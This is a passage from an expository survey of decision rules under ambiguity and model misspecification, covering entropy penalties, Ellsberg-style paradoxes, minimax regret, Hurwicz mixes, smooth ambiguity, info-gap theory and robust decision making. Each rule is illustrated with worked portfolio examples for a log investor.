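Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, Lars Peter Hansen, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci address this objection in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*. They start from a set of structured models, which the decision maker has substantive reasons to consider but regards as simplifications. The model chooser may use any of them free of charge and may also go outside the set for a price. She maximises

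min over P of [ E_P U + lambda × (relative entropy of P against the nearest structured model) ].

With a single structured model, this reduces to the ordinary entropy penalty, and as lambda grows very large it becomes the worst-case rule over the set.

In the running example, let the structured models be those with |phi| at most 0.1, and let lambda be 2. Against a positive holding w, the model chooser sets phi to −0.1 − w·s/lambda. The log investor's best holding is 0.67 instead of 1, and the worst-case excess return is 2.7%. Her growth rate is at least 1.33% − d², where d is how far phi lies outside the bound. If the true excess return is −1%, d is 0.25 and this floor is −4.9%, while her actual growth rate is −1.6%. She now has some guarantee under every constant drift, though it is weak far outside the structured set. She has to choose lambda as well as the bound.

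### Paradoxes of ambiguity aversion

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that anyone who finds Ellsberg's choices rational must accept consequences that she would find embarrassing. In their version of Ellsberg's urn experiment, somebody draws a ball and tells the person whether it is yellow. If it is not, she bets on red or black for a $100 prize. For simplicity, a dollar is worth one unit of utility.

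Suppose she can pay $30 in advance to receive $100 if the ball is yellow. If she pays and plans to bet on black, she receives $100 unless the ball is red, so the plan is worth $67 − $30 = $37. If she does not pay, her best plan is to bet on red, which is worth $33, so she pays. At a price of $40, she would refuse and plan to bet on red. Once she hears that the ball is not yellow, the payment can bring her nothing. Economists teach students to ignore such sunk costs, yet her bet depends on whether she paid.

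She could instead decide again after the news. She updates every model in her set and finds that the chance of red is now between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black between 0 and 2/3. Red has the better worst case, so she drops her plan and bets on red. Suppose someone had also offered her the same package for $29 with the bet fixed on red. She would have turned it down, but accepting it would have left her a dollar richer whichever colour is drawn.

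If she foresees the switch, she will prefer not to learn whether the ball is yellow. Once she has bought the package, she values it at $67 if she must bet on black without that information and at $33 if she will receive it, so she would pay up to $33 to avoid learning it, even though the information is free.

Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed that, after hearing the news, she keep only the models that support her original plan. In this example, she would discard the models with fewer than 15 black balls. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that her beliefs would then depend on her plans as well as on the evidence.

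Epstein and Schneider's remedy is to use a rectangular set of models. But in the urn example, to make the set rectangular for this news she has to allow any chance of red from 1/9 to 1, although she knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. The paradoxes do not affect the investor with a bound on phi, whose set is already rectangular for news about prices, but they do affect an investor who is unsure about a drift that never changes.

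Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that Ellsberg's choices come from a habit applied in the wrong setting. In ordinary life, whoever offers a bet may have fixed the odds, so it is wise to avoid bets with unknown odds. In the laboratory, nobody can change the urn. On this view, an investor has good reason for caution when she trades with better-informed people, and less when she merely lacks data. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), they accept that the Bayesian method does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them. Gilboa and Marinacci consider it more rational to admit ignorance than to "pretend that one knows what cannot be known". The paradoxes show that admitting ignorance has drawbacks when news arrives between planning and acting, but they do not help the investor choose a prior.

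### Regret and a mix of best and worst

An investor can compare some portfolios without taking any attitude to ambiguity. In a theory that Truman Bewley proposed in 1986, a person prefers one act to another only if it has higher expected utility under every model in her set. If the excess return lies between 4% and 8%, w = 1 is better than any smaller holding under every model, and w = 2 is better than any larger one. Between 1 and 2 the ranking depends on the model, so the investor needs a rule to choose.

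| Rule | Stock fraction w | Growth if b = 4% | Growth if b = 6% | Growth if b = 8% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case (maximin) | 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Mix with weight 0.75 on the worst case | 1.25 | 1.9 | 4.4 | 6.9 | 1.1 |
| Minimax regret | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Best case | 2 | 0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |

Growth is in percent a year above the bank rate. Regret is the growth the investor misses by not knowing the drift. In percentage points, regret equals 2(w − w*)², where w is her holding and w* is the best holding for the true drift. Savage proposed in 1951 to make the largest regret as small as possible. Since w* runs from 1 to 2, the holding that does this is the midpoint, 1.5.

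This is also Merton's holding, and it stays at 1.5 however wide the bound is, because the band is symmetric around 6%. A log investor who minimises regret is therefore no more cautious when she knows less. Her choice can also depend on options she would never take. Suppose a broker forbids holdings above 1.5. If the excess return is 8%, the best she could have done falls from 8% a year to 7.5%, so she regrets caution less. The largest regret is now smallest at w = 1.375. The worst-case rule does not have this defect, because the score it gives a portfolio does not depend on the alternatives.

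Hurwicz proposed a less pessimistic rule that takes a weighted average of the worst and best results. If the investor puts weight alpha on the worst case and 1 − alpha on the best, she acts as if the excess return were 8% − alpha × 4%, and holds w = 2 − alpha. At alpha = 1/2 she again holds 1.5. If alpha is below 1/2, she holds more stock the less she knows about the drift. Gilboa and Marinacci report that the rule is hard to justify. For alpha strictly between 0 and 1, choices do not cleanly separate the set of models from the attitude to it, and in one well-known axiom system with finitely many states, alpha can only be 0 or 1.

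Chen and Xu (2026), in *α-robust utility maximization with intractable claims*, apply the mix to an investor who will also receive a payment, such as an inheritance, with a known distribution but an unknown relation to the market. (Their alpha is the weight on the best case.) Suppose her portfolio is equally likely to gain or lose $10, and the inheritance is equally likely to be $20 or nothing. In the worst case, the inheritance arrives only when the portfolio gains, so she either gains $30 or loses $10. In the best case, it arrives only when the portfolio loses, so she gains $10 for certain. Chen and Xu show that, for mixtures of exponential utilities, her score depends only on the separate distributions of her trading wealth and the payment. They use this to restate the trading problem as choosing a distribution of final wealth, which they solve numerically.

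### Smooth ambiguity

In 2005 Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a smoother compromise that uses every model. A person gives each model a probability, calculates her expected utility under each, and then averages a concave function of those expected utilities. The concave function makes her dislike differences in expected utility between models, as a concave utility function makes her dislike differences between outcomes.

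Suppose the log investor gives even odds to constant excess returns of 4% and 8%, keeps her holding fixed for 25 years and uses the function −exp(−A·x)/A, where A measures her aversion to ambiguity. When A is near zero, she considers only the average drift and holds 1.5. She holds 1.23 when A = 1 and 1.01 when A = 5, and her holding approaches the worst-case value of 1 as A grows without limit.

This rule also comes from a game. For this function, the entropy-penalty formula applies to the probabilities of the drifts instead of those of the price paths. The model chooser can change these probabilities, with a penalty of 1/A per unit of relative entropy. At A = 1, it raises the probability of the 4% drift from 50% to 77%. The average excess return falls to 4.9%, and Merton's rule gives 1.23.

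Borgonovo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Nonconcave Portfolio Choice under Smooth Ambiguity*, use a general version of this game for an investor who learns about a constant drift from prices. Because of the concave function, she might later want to abandon her plan. They rewrite her problem as a worst case over priors. For any one prior, she faces an ordinary Bayesian problem, which she solves consistently over time. Their main application is a fund manager whose option-like pay gives him a share of gains above a target but not of losses, which encourages him to gamble. Ambiguity aversion shifts his prior towards bad markets, so he takes less risk.

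The smooth rule separates what the investor believes from how much she dislikes ambiguity, which the worst-case rule cannot do. But it requires her to assign a probability to every model. That may be feasible for a single unknown drift, but it is much harder for everything a market might do over fifty years.

### Info-gap theory

In the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory, the decision maker starts from her best estimate and states the result she needs. She then chooses the plan that can tolerate the largest error in the estimate and still deliver that result.

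Suppose the log investor needs growth of at least g percent a year above the bank rate. With holding w, she gets it as long as the bound on phi is no greater than

0.3 − 0.1·w − g/(20·w).

If g is 2, the best choice is w = 1, for which this tolerance is 0.1, compared with 0.092 for w = 0.75 and 0.083 for w = 1.5. If the investor needs only 0.5%, the best holding is w = 0.5 and the tolerance is 0.2.

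These are the portfolios of the worst-case game, which gives w = 1 and a guarantee of 2% with a bound of 0.1, and w = 0.5 and a guarantee of 0.5% with a bound of 0.2. Maximin fixes the set and maximises the guarantee, while info-gap theory fixes the guarantee and maximises the set. The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich has argued on such grounds that info-gap theory is a form of Wald's maximin rather than a new approach. He also objects that the analysis is local, because it spreads outwards from the estimate and stops at the first failure, but under deep uncertainty the estimate may be badly wrong.

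For example, suppose plan A gives the required result only for excess returns from 4% to 8%, while plan B gives it for all excess returns except those between 7% and 7.5%. Around an estimate of 6%, A tolerates an error of 2 points and B only 1, so the theory favours A, although B works for almost all excess returns. Ben-Haim replies that his method needs no bound on the error, so the user need not name a worst case. That is a practical advantage for a pension fund that knows what return it needs but not how to bound phi. The criticism about locality still applies if the fund's estimate is poor.

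### Robust decision making

Lempert and colleagues try to avoid relying on one estimate. Their method, robust decision making, has four elements:

- Analysts consider a large ensemble of scenarios, from hundreds to millions.
- They look for strategies that do reasonably well compared with the alternatives across the ensemble, judged by the values of all the parties.
- They prefer strategies that adapt to new information.
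- People and computers explore the scenarios together, with people proposing strategies and computers searching for futures in which they fail.

In robust decision making, analysts start with a proposed strategy, stress-test it and revise it. Lempert contrasts this with "predict then act", where they first forecast the future and then choose the best action for it.

The 2003 study applied the method to economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century, with a group of RAND experts representing parties with different opinions. No fixed near-term strategy proved robust, so the team turned to strategies that change with conditions. They also looked for the futures in which their preferred strategy, Safety Valve, performed worst.

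The investor's problem is small enough to do by hand. Say that a portfolio fails if its growth rate is below the bank rate. This happens when the excess return is less than w·s²/2, which gives these thresholds:

| Strategy | Volatility 15% | Volatility 20% | Volatility 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1.5 | 1.7% | 3.0% | 6.8% |
| w = 1 | 1.1% | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| w = 0.04/s² | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The first two strategies fail mainly when a low excess return coincides with high volatility. Under the third, the investor cuts her holding when she observes higher volatility, so the strategy fails only if the excess return is below 2%, whatever the volatility. In calm markets, however, its threshold is higher than that of w = 1. Trustees who disagree about probabilities can still discuss whether they could accept each kind of failure. Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty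 and the Great Acceleration* that relying on predictions under deep uncertainty can undermine trust and hinder good decisions.

The drawback of this approach is that it does not pick a portfolio. Reasonable people can read the table and choose different rows, whereas the worst-case game has one answer for each model set and utility function. The search also covers only the futures that the scenario generator can produce. Lempert and colleagues want the ensemble to be wide enough that one scenario comes close to whatever happens, and the investor's guarantee in the worst-case game depends on the same premise.
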